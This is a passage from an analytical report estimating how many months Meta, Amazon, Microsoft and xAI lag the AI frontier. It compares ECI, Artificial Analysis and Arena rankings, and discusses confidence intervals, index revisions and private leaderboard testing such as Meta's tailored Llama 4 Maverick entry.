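The later models recalled no more facts than the first one but were better at declining to answer when unsure. Most users would count that as an improvement, since a wrong answer can do more harm than none. xAI's Grok 4.5 changed in the opposite way, recalling more facts but also making up more answers. Muse Ember takes Meta's approach furthest. It declined 64% of the questions and got 21.1% right, compared with 34.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

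This mix of strengths lowers Meta's score on the current index. Two of its best results are on GDP.pdf, where Muse Wonder Full came first, and AutomationBench-AA, where Muse Wonder was level with GPT-6 Astra. These two tests make up only 10% of the index, while factual recall and coding make up 40%. The 17-point deficit would therefore overstate how far Meta trails for companies that want a model to process documents and automate office software, but not for those that want one to write code or answer factual questions.

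## How far behind have Microsoft and Amazon been?

Amazon was about six months behind the frontier when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Its previous flagship, Nova 2 Pro, was probably seven or eight months behind when it came out a year earlier, and the lag grew until Ergo because Amazon released no successor in between. Microsoft's best result is Phi-4, a small model that was only three months behind in December 2024, but that figure is too old to show where Microsoft stands now.

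There is much less evidence on Microsoft and Amazon than on xAI or Meta. In Epoch AI's August 2026 data, Amazon has one model with an ECI score, and Microsoft has several, all from its Phi series of small models. The table shows the lag in months for three models: the best Phi-3 model, Phi-4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The last column gives the range of lags consistent with the confidence interval for each model's score.

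| Model | Release date | ECI (confidence interval) | First model at least as good | Matched-score lag | Lag across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 small (Microsoft) | 23 Apr 2024 | 121.4 (117.9–124.2) | GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 3 Dec 2024 | 123.7 (112.5–127.7) | GPT-4, 14 Mar 2023 | 20.7 | 6.7 to at least 20.7 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 12 Dec 2024 | 131.0 (127.8–135.0) | o1-preview and o1-mini, 12 Sep 2024 | 3.0 | 3.0 to 7.0 |

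### Microsoft's small models

Phi-4 scored very well for the amount of computation used to train it. xAI's December version of Grok 2 has the same release date and almost the same score (130.8), but Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 32 times as much computation. Phi-4 also scored two points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 41 times as much.

The three-month lag slightly understates how far behind Phi-4 was. Phi-4 scored 5.5 points below o1-mini, the best model at the time, and that gap equals 4.7 months of progress at the usual rate. As with Grok 2, if Phi-4 had scored about a point lower, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been the first model to match it, and the lag would have been almost six months.

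Microsoft's larger general-purpose models belong to the MAI series. The first text model in the series, MAI-1-preview, entered the Arena in 13th place in August 2025. To convert that rank into a lag in months, we would need the scores and release dates of the models above it, and one company can hold several of those places with versions of the same model. The August ECI table includes no MAI models, so we can't use it to estimate the lag either. Phi-4's three-month lag is a poor substitute, because a company's success with small models in 2024 is weak evidence about its large models in 2026.

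### Nova Pro, Nova Premier and Nova 2

Amazon announced the first Nova models in December 2024, after almost two years of speculation about whether it would launch a competitor (Goldman, 2024, *Amazon’s new Nova models are part of its master plan*). Nova Pro scored slightly below the original GPT-4 on the ECI, almost 21 months after GPT-4's release. It was 12.8 points behind the frontier, or 11 months at the usual rate of progress. The 21-month lag is so much longer than the 11-month one because the frontier barely moved in the year after GPT-4.

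Neither number is reliable. Nova Pro's confidence interval is more than 15 points wide, compared with about six for Grok 2. At the top of the interval, the first model to match Nova Pro would be GPT-4o, and the lag would be 6.7 months. At the bottom, Nova Pro would be worse than the largest Llama 2 model, from July 2023.

Nova Premier followed in April 2025 and Nova 2 in December. Neither has an ECI score, but both have scores on the Artificial Analysis index, as reported in *Amazon Steps Forward*:

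| Model | Artificial Analysis index, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (the leader) | 73 |
| Nova 2 Pro Preview, medium reasoning | 62 |
| Nova 2 Pro Preview, no reasoning | 42 |
| Nova Premier | 32 |

Amazon therefore gained 30 points in about seven months, and 20 of them came from letting the model reason before it answered. The new model was still 11 points behind Google's.

Amazon's own tests put Nova 2 Pro closer to the leaders. It matched or beat Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16. If Nova 2 Pro was about as capable as Sonnet 4.5, its ECI would have been about 147. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level in April 2025, so Nova 2 Pro would have trailed by roughly seven to eight months. The true lag may have been longer, since Amazon chose the benchmarks.

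Price was a larger part of Amazon's case. Amazon (2025) advertised Nova 2's "industry-leading price-performance", and Artificial Analysis' testing costs give this some support. Its benchmarks cost about $662 to run with Nova 2 Pro, $817 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Amazon’s Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*.

Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's AI research at the time, rejected the rankings altogether. He told Heath in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* that the tests were "frankly getting noisy", and that a real comparison would require all models to be trained on the same data and tested on questions no developer had seen. Heath called this position convenient, because Amazon's previous flagship model ranked 79th in the Arena. Prasad had a point about unseen questions, but noise alone can't plausibly explain a rank that low.

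Amazon then went a year without a new Nova release. Peter DeSantis, the AI chief at Amazon's cloud division, acknowledged the gap and customers' awkward questions about it, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If Nova 2 Pro was level with o3, Amazon's lag had reached about 19 months by the end of November 2026. Meta had almost the same lag just before it released Muse Spark.

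### Ergo

Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model of its own. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Amazon designed it for long agentic tasks, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Amazon (2026) published results on twelve tests, three of which it had built itself from work in its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. The table shows eight of the twelve:

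| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
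| Terminal-Bench-Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1,615 | 1,672 | 1,135 | 1,570 | 1,797 |

Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. Amazon described Ergo's result as "in the mix with the frontier", which is generous given the 20-point gap. The gap on Ultra Long Horizon was twice as large.

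Whether Ergo was the best open-weight model depends on whether it is judged by Amazon's tests or public ones. It beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's tests but on only one of the nine public ones, FrontierSWE v2. Amazon considers its own tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training. That protects against a model memorising the answers, but developers can still benefit from knowing what kind of work a test contains, and Amazon's developers know the company's work better than Moonshot AI's do.

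Amazon's tests may still be better than some public ones at separating the strongest models. On DeepSWE, Ergo beat both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and even GPT-5.5 was only five points behind Ergo. On Amazon's coding test, the same four models were spread over 30 points. Ergo's large loss to Opus 5.5 on that test is also more convincing than its win over Kimi, because Amazon had no reason to make its own model look worse.

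Only two of Ergo's twelve scores came from independently run leaderboards. Those were for AutomationBench-AA and AA-Briefcase, which test office work and make up 20% of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, and Ergo beat GPT-6 Astra on both. Amazon also reported that Ergo trailed Astra by 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 47 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up another 25% of the index. Amazon's table omits the other five parts, including the tests of factual recall and research-level physics, so Ergo's broader abilities are harder to judge.

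Amazon also emphasized speed and price in this launch. On its coding test, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 a task, which Amazon says is about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost. But Ergo fails more often than Opus 5.5, so cost per completed task is a fairer measure. It was about $2.16 for Ergo, $2.70 for Kimi and $16.50 for Opus 5.5, or nearly eight times as much for Opus 5.5 as for Ergo.

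### Where the six-month estimate comes from

The best estimate of Ergo's lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher. He plotted the scores of proprietary models over time and counted how many days open-weight models took to match them. This is matched-score lag with proprietary models as the reference group. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days (5.8 months) behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

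The scale was probably not the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the same 93 days for Kimi and refers to a separate "Progress Index v1". The current Intelligence Index would also have been a poor choice, because only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's (2026) gallery had a version 5 score at the start of November.

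Raschka appears to have counted up to 3 December, not to each model's release. Ergo's 177 days, counted back from 3 December, give 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Counted back from Ergo's release on 1 December, they give 7 June, which doesn't match any major release covered so far. Kimi's 93 days, counted back from 3 December, give 1 September, which would fit Claude Fable 5.1, since that model was on the Artificial Analysis index by 2 September.

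If this reading is right, the two figures understate how much faster Moonshot AI followed the frontier. Ergo's lag was two days shorter on its release day, at 175 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi had been available to developers since 23 October, when it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index to Opus 5.5's 58. On that day it would have been 52 days behind. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so the lag would be at most 64 days for anyone who wanted to download the model.

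Amazon's results are consistent with a lag of about six months. Its model Ergo beat GPT-5.5, from April, on all twelve tests and Claude Opus 4.8, from 28 May, on eleven. It lost on nine to GPT-6 Astra, which was on the Artificial Analysis index by 9 September. The best models therefore probably passed Ergo's overall level between late May and early September, which puts Amazon roughly three to six months behind.

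A narrower estimate comes from OpenAI's scores on Amazon's coding test, which rose from 55.3% for GPT-5.5 to 80.8% for Astra. If progress was steady between those models, OpenAI reached Ergo's 65.4% in mid-June, five and a half months before Ergo came out. Because this estimate relies on that assumption and on one company's test, it is a check on Raschka's figure, not a replacement for it.

Amazon may also have roughly caught up with xAI. Ergo scored higher than Grok 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (46.2% to 38.0%) and DeepSWE (74.2% to 71.0%), but lower on AA-Briefcase (1,615 to 1,657). Each company ran its own Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE tests, possibly under different conditions. xAI also released Grok 4.7 ten weeks before Ergo.

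### Why these lags are less certain than those of Meta and xAI

A missing score can distort an estimated lag more than an inaccurate one. Nova Pro is still Amazon's highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's August table. Applying the matched-score method to that table would put Amazon 41 months behind, because GPT-4 reached Nova Pro's level in March 2023. The calculation would leave out Nova Premier and Nova 2, which Amazon released after Nova Pro but which have no scores in the table.

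xAI has eight rows in the table of Grok lags, so one bad score there affects only part of the history. For Amazon, one score has to represent everything before 2026. Even that score is poorly supported, as its wide interval shows, and the smaller Nova Lite and Nova Micro appear in Epoch AI's table without any score. Outside testers have less reason to spend money on models that few people expect to lead.

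Measuring the lags this way also assumes that each company built its best model to get the highest possible score, which is doubtful for both. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Amazon trained Nova Pro with less than a third of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4 almost two years earlier. Microsoft used less than a twentieth of GPT-4's computation for Phi-4. A model that matches an old flagship with much less computation can be a technical success even if its lag is long.

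As with Meta, long gaps between releases also make the measured lag depend more on the date chosen. Amazon's lag was probably about 19 months on 30 November 2026 and about six months the next day. It averaged about 13 months over the year before Ergo, although Amazon's researchers must have been working on Ergo for much of that time.

### Would a company with a frontier model have released it?

These uncertainties could all be excuses, because either Amazon or Microsoft would probably have shown a leading model if it had been able to build one. Both are among the world's richest companies and rent out computing power on a huge scale, and a leading model would bring them customers and prestige.

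Amazon's year without a Nova release supports this argument. Its customers were asking about its models, so it had a strong reason to publish anything impressive. The model it then released, Ergo, trailed Opus 5.5 by 20 points on Amazon's own coding test. It would be hard to explain why Amazon released Ergo if it had a secret model as good as Opus. Microsoft has also publicised a large model that it didn't release. In October 2021, it and the chipmaker Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, which took almost three times as much computation to train as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimates.

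The argument is weaker evidence of what the companies could have built if they had tried. Both earn money by renting out other developers' models, so they could offer customers the best models without training them. Microsoft also had a contractual reason to hold back, because its agreement with OpenAI did not let it pursue artificial general intelligence on its own until the two renegotiated in October 2025.

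Silence is therefore good evidence that a company has no frontier model ready, but it doesn't reliably show how far behind the company is. In November 2026, an observer could have correctly inferred that Amazon had nothing to match Opus 5.5, but would have overestimated Amazon's lag by about a year if they had assumed that Nova 2 was the best it could do.

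## Do rankings by human votes give the same answer?

Rankings by human votes often give a different answer. In March 2026, xAI stood second in the Arena, only eight points behind the leader. On the ECI, the Grok model that xAI released a month later was seven to eight months behind. Both figures could be right, because most Arena voters ask easier questions than those in the ECI's benchmarks.

### How votes become a score

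A visitor to the Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels A and B. The visitor can send as many more messages as they like before choosing the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't influence it, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

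Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the Arena avoids this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport. It gives each model a strength, π, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models need not have met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. The published score, R, is a logarithm of the strength, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. In terms of scores, the formula becomes

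probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

In March Anthropic had 1,503 points and xAI 1,495, a difference of 8. Dividing by 400 gives 0.02, and 10^(−0.02) is 0.955, so Anthropic's model should win 1 / 1.955, or 51.2%, of the votes against xAI's, leaving ties aside.

If voters compared only these two models, it would take about 7,200 votes to show that an 8-point lead was clearly more than luck. Each score therefore has a confidence interval, which narrows as votes come in. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval was ±10 points after 4,255 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6's was ±3 points after 84,109.

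The Arena also corrects for style. Voters tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold type, even when the content is no better. Style control estimates how many points these features are worth and removes their effect from the scores. In May 2026 the Arena began to count votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats. According to LMArena, those voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, and the calculation now adjusts for both biases in a similar way.

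### The near-tie of March 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* recorded the best score for each company, with style control on. The last column applies the formula above.

| Company | Score, March 2026 | Expected share of votes against Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 48.8% |
| Google | 1,494 | 48.7% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 46.8% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 42.3% |
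| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 38.8% |
| Meta | 1,335 | 27.5% |

Stanford HAI concluded that the best models were converging, since the top four were within 25 points of each other, compared with about 97 a year earlier. But the gap would also shrink if the models had become too good for voters to tell apart with the questions they ask.

The Arena and the ECI give different results partly because they compare different models. Grok 4.3 Beta, which was seven to eight months behind on the ECI, didn't exist in March. xAI's 1,495 points in the Arena probably belonged to Grok 4.20, which joined the text ranking on 25 February. On the ECI, Grok 4.20 was two to three months behind on its release day. In the Arena, only Anthropic scored higher than xAI, and its Claude Opus 4.6 had come out 12 days before Grok 4.20.

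So the same model was 12 days behind on one scale and two to three months on the other. The order of the companies also differed. xAI was 14 points ahead of OpenAI in the Arena, while OpenAI led the ECI with GPT-5.4 Pro. The Arena apparently tested only the standard GPT-5.4, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why voters see so little difference

Arena (2026), the organisation that runs the ranking, introduces it with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" It classes about a third of the prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level. If both models answer an easy question correctly, the vote depends on tone, length or chance. When Singh and colleagues did their study, prompts could have at most 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents.

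Easy questions can hide a large difference in ability. If one model wins 80% of the votes on expert-level prompts, it leads by 241 points on those prompts. But if they make up only 5.5% of all prompts and the model wins exactly half the votes on the rest, it wins 51.65% of the votes overall, a lead of only about 11 points.

In the ranking for 23–29 November, published in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had 1,503 points and its Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, had 1,502. Voters in everyday chat liked the new model no better than the old one, although it was much more capable. Fable 5.2 is about 18 points ahead on the ECI, which is more than a year of progress at the usual rate.

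Voters see larger differences between models when they can try out the result. In Arena's web development ranking, voters compare web pages that the models have built. Fable 5.2 came first in that ranking, and the top ten models were spread over 77 points, compared with 26 in the text ranking. A technical subject alone does not produce this spread, since the top 15 models are within 22 points of each other when Arena ranks answers to text prompts about software.

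### Where the four companies stand

The table gives each company's position in late November 2026. The text ranking comes from Arena and the web-development ranking from IT之家.

| Company | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1st (Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527) | 4th (Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,769) |
| Meta | 4th (Muse Wonder, 1,512) | outside the top 10 |
| Anthropic | 5th (Claude Opus 5.5, 1,507) | 1st (Claude Fable 5.2, 1,822) |
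| OpenAI | outside the top 15 | 6th (GPT-6 Astra, 1,764) |
| xAI | outside the top 15 | 29th (Grok 4.7, 1,639) |
| Amazon | outside the top 15 | outside the top 10 |
| Microsoft | outside the top 15 | outside the top 10 |

Meta has gained the most since March. Three of its models were in the top 15 for text, and Muse Wonder ranked above every model from Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI has fallen since March and had no model in the top 15. The 15th model had 1,493 points, so xAI's best was at least 34 points behind Google's best, but it could still expect to win up to 45% of votes against that model. In web development, Grok 4.7 was 183 points behind Fable 5.2 and could expect to win only about 26% of votes against it.

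Amazon's position is much less certain. In an undated ranking without style control, Arena put an Amazon model 53rd with 1,449 points, below two Grok models with 1,451. Neither was Grok 4.7, which costs more. The Amazon model had only 3,522 votes, so its true rank could have been from 39th to 89th. Another Arena ranking, for hard prompts, put an Amazon model 100th, with a possible range from 48th to 155th. Amazon's last addition to the text ranking before Ergo appears to have been an experimental Nova model in March 2026.

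Microsoft has no recent text model in these rankings. The last one it entered seems to be MAI-1-preview, from August 2025, though it has since added several image generators.

### Why Arena points convert badly into months

The scores are so close together that a few points can change a matched-score lag by months. Muse Wonder's 1,512 points put it 12 days behind Gemini 4 Argon, the first model to score at least as high. With 1,504 points, it would have been level with Claude Fable 5, from June, and four months behind. With 1,503, it would have been matched to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and eight months behind. Muse Wonder's confidence interval is ±6 and Fable 5's is ±4, so a four-month lag is within the margin of error.

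Dividing the gap by the rate of progress is no more reliable, because that rate changes. The top score rose by about 5 points a month between early 2023 and March 2026, but by just under 3 points a month from March to late November, when it went from 1,503 to 1,527. xAI's 8-point gap in March could therefore represent a lag of between a month and a half and almost three months.

The same conversion gives an implausible result for OpenAI. Its best text model was at least 34 points behind Google's in November, which would be about a year at the recent rate. But its GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index in September. Arena voters preferred other models in conversation, which has little to do with how long OpenAI would need to build a more capable model.

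The scale can also shift over time. Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in both March and November 2026, which suggests that the scale was fairly steady that year, but over longer periods the voters and their prompts change. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts not in English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. The organisers stop showing most old models to voters, so those models' scores depend on past questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. Matching a new model to one that voters last saw years ago is therefore risky.

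### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

Companies can also improve their position by tailoring models to the Arena's voters. In April 2025, Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was different from the Llama 4 Maverick it had released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the Arena's organisers said Meta should have made clearer that this was a custom version, built to "optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the public version to the Arena and tightened their rules.

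The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the model entered the ranking in second place. Second place then required just over 1,400 points, but Meta's best score in March 2026 was 1,335. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because of style control, but a gap of about 70 points is hard to explain by that alone. In early April 2025, the ranking showed Meta almost level with the frontier, while the public model was 6.7 months behind on the ECI.

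### How much does private testing help?

Singh and colleagues studied whether such tailoring was more widespread. They combined data on about two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles with a web crawler and used the models' answers about their identity.

A developer could test many private variants in the Arena, see their scores and publish only the best. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those in the Arena's ranking for images. Google had tested ten. Amazon was also among the heaviest users of private testing, while the paper found no private models from universities.

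A developer that chooses the best of many scores has an advantage over a competitor with only one entry, even if the variants are equally good. Every score includes some luck, and the highest is likely to be one of the luckier ones. If the variants do differ, the developer also learns which one voters like most.

The size of the advantage is much less clear. The paper gives simulated estimates of about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing twenty. Under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't give a smaller advantage, so these estimates are not a reliable guide.

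The researchers also ran two small experiments in the Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Each score had an interval of about ±20, so chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points more than a quarter of the time. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Chance is a less likely explanation for this 38-point gap.

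Private testing also gives developers data, because they receive the prompts that people send to their models. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, while the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data didn't improve the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%.

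Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the Arena. According to the passage Willison quoted, they started the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than proprietary ones. That gave them a motive to find fault, but the count of Meta's variants doesn't depend on their opinion, and the organisers did not dispute it in their reply.

### The Arena's reply and its new rules

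Arena rejected the claim that private testing adds 100 points, saying that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It calculated that a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge, so the training experiment can't show for certain how people would vote. It denied giving large companies special treatment, saying that any developer could test several models. Cohere had tested nine in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

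The organisers are right that the effect of luck fades with fresh votes. Muse Wonder had more than 17,000 votes by late November, so very little of its score can be due to a lucky test. But a developer that picks the variant voters like most keeps that advantage. The organisers see this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is true only if the model that wins in the Arena is also the best for other work, and the Maverick episode is a reason to doubt that it is.

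Even 11 points would matter near the top. In November, 11 points separated third place from tenth, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate.

The rules have since become stricter. In September 2025, the Arena introduced the "preliminary" label for models with too few votes since their release. It also began filtering out votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, the organisers remove it from the ranking until they can test it again. These rules would have made it much harder for Meta to enter a special version of Maverick.

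The organisers have not adopted the researchers' main proposal, to publish every variant's score. Developers can still test several unreleased models, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want to release.

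## How much does the answer depend on the test chosen and on measurement error?

A model's measured lag can change by about four months depending on the index used. Five models (Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1, Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6) have lags on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index, and the ECI lag is longer for all five. The difference averages 3.9 months, and is 2.6 months for Muse Spark and 5.5 for Grok 4.3. By chance alone, the same index would give the longer lag for all five models about one time in 16, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how the two indices work.

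### How uncertain is an ECI score?

In Epoch AI's August table, Muse Spark scores 154.57 points, with an interval from 151.11 to 162.37. If its true score were at the bottom of the interval, Gemini 3 Pro would have been the first model to reach that score, and Meta would have been 4.6 months behind on release day. If it were at the top, Muse Spark would have been the highest-scoring model, 4.5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro.

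GPT-5.4 Pro's score also has an interval, from 155.37 to 165.49. If Muse Spark is at the bottom of its interval and GPT-5.4 Pro is at the top, Muse Spark is 14.4 points behind, or about a year of progress. In the opposite case, it is seven points ahead, or almost six months of progress.

These extremes are misleading because the two models probably share much of their error. A stretched tape measure gives the wrong height for two children, but the taller child still comes out taller. Something similar seems to affect the ECI. For nearly every recent model, the interval extends further above the score than below it, and the distance above grows with the score. That distance is 4.0 points for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 6.3 for GPT-5, 7.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 9.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Unrelated errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The data probably leave it unclear how long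 the upper part of the scale is, and a longer scale would raise all the best models together.

If the errors were entirely shared, both models would sit at the same point in their intervals, and Muse Spark's deficit would hardly change:

| | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Deficit in points | Deficit in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 151.11 | 155.37 | 4.3 | 3.4–3.7 |
| Published score | 154.57 | 157.91 | 3.3 | 2.7–2.9 |
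| Top of the interval | 162.37 | 165.49 | 3.1 | 2.5–2.7 |

The true values are between these figures and the extremes, since each model also has some error of its own. The lower halves of the intervals, which are 3.5 points long for Muse Spark and 2.5 for GPT-5.4 Pro, give a rough minimum for Muse Spark's own error. Independent errors add as squares, so if all of GPT-5.4 Pro's 2.5 points are shared, the error specific to Muse Spark is √(3.46² − 2.54²), or 2.3 points. That is about two months of progress, so Muse Spark was probably between one and five months behind the frontier.

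The intervals in Epoch AI's September data are much narrower than in its earlier data. Grok 4.3 Beta's, for example, shrank from 9.0 points to 2.8. A few weeks of extra test results can't easily explain such a change, so Epoch AI may have begun to leave out the shared part of the error.

The scores also change by "a few points" when Epoch AI recalculates the index, according to Globaia. Three runs put Muse Spark's lag at 2.0, 3.9 and 4.6 months, a spread about as large as the error just estimated.

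### Small tests make noisy scores

Artificial Analysis itself tests the models on its index, under uniform conditions, but some of its tests are small. Coding and science make up half of version 5 of the index, and Artificial Analysis lists only 308 tasks for that half: 132 in FrontierCode, 70 in Terminal-Bench-Science, 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 40 in CritPt, the physics test. A different set of equally difficult tasks would give somewhat different scores.

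A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that passes half of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the margin of error is 12 percentage points. The test makes up 10% of the index, so it adds 1.2 points of uncertainty to the index score. By the same calculation, FrontierCode adds 1.3 points, CritPt 1.5 and Terminal-Bench-Science 1.8. Because errors on different tests partly cancel out, the combined margin for the four is about 3 points.

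That is an upper limit, because Artificial Analysis runs each of these tasks three or five times, which reduces the effect of luck on single attempts, though it doesn't add new tasks. Rival models also face the same tasks, so they share part of this error, as on the ECI. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on version 5 is too small to rank the two, but its 14-point lead over Muse Wonder is far larger than chance could produce.

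### A new version can move a company by months

Artificial Analysis introduced eight versions of its index between June and November 2026. Some changed only the grading, while others replaced whole tests. In each row below, both models stayed the same and only the index changed:

| Change of version | Follower | Leader or rival | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 (June) | Muse Spark, 52 → 43 | GPT-5.4, 57 → 51 | 5 → 8 |
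| 4.1 to 4.1.1 (August) | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 → 57 | Claude Opus 5, 61 → 63 | 7 → 6 |
| 4.3 to 5 (October) | Muse Wonder Full, 56 → 50 or less | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 → 58 | 2 → 8 or more |
| 4.3 to 5 (October) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 → 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 → 58 | 3 → 12 |

The June figures come from Artificial Analysis' original announcement of Muse Spark, its later summary of the series, and The Decoder's report on Muse Spark 1.1.

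In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer AI model to grade three tests and corrected the grading of the simulated bank job. Most models' scores changed by less than a point. Muse Spark 1.2, released the day before, gained 2.7 points, more than any other model. Opus 5's score also rose, so Meta's deficit shrank by only about a point.

The October change mattered more. Before it, Chen put Meta's best model, Muse Wonder Full, two points behind Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Under version 5, Artificial Analysis placed Google's Gemini 4 Argon sixth, with 50 points, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Muse Wonder Full was also tested, so it scored at most 50, while Astra rose to 57. Within two weeks, Muse Wonder Full had gone from three points ahead of Astra to at least seven behind.

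The time lag also changed. On the old version, Meta was at most 33 days behind. On the new one, Astra comfortably beats Meta's model, and Artificial Analysis had already published results for Astra on 3 September, so Meta is at least 39 days behind and possibly several months.

The reduced weight of GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, explains at most about a quarter of the six or more points by which the gap between Muse Wonder Full and Opus 5.5 widened. Muse Wonder Full had the best score on the test, but that score was only 33%, so it lost at most 1.65 points relative to any rival when version 5 cut the test's weight from 10% to 5%. The rest must come from the other changes in version 5, which dropped the professional-work test GDPval-AA, a scientific coding test and a test of reasoning over long texts, and added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science.

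Part of the widening may be an effect of the scale. For the new version of CritPt, Artificial Analysis started with 70 physics questions and removed 30 that seven frontier models had solved in every attempt. On the remaining 40, Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both can answer all 30 removed questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points. Removing easy questions widens the gap even though the models haven't changed. A ten-point gap on version 5 may therefore represent a shorter lag than a ten-point gap on version 4.3.

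Stretching can't change the order of two models, however. Muse Wonder Full fell behind Astra because the new selection of tests suits Astra better.

### The Progress Index

On the same day as version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, for comparing models over time. It uses item response theory, the method behind the ECI, to put models on what Artificial Analysis calls "one scale that stays consistent", so adding a hard test doesn't lower every model's score.

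Its scores should suffer less than the ECI's from differences in testing conditions, because it draws on Artificial Analysis' own evaluations, whereas Epoch AI also accepts results from developers. It shares the ECI's main limitation. The calculation can allow for difficult tests, but it can't account for abilities that no test in the collection covers.

Raschka's estimates for Ergo and Kimi appear to come from this index. If so, they avoid the problem in the last row of the table. Kimi's deficit on the Intelligence Index quadrupled overnight, but a lag of 93 days on a continuous scale wouldn't have changed.

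### Reasoning effort and tools

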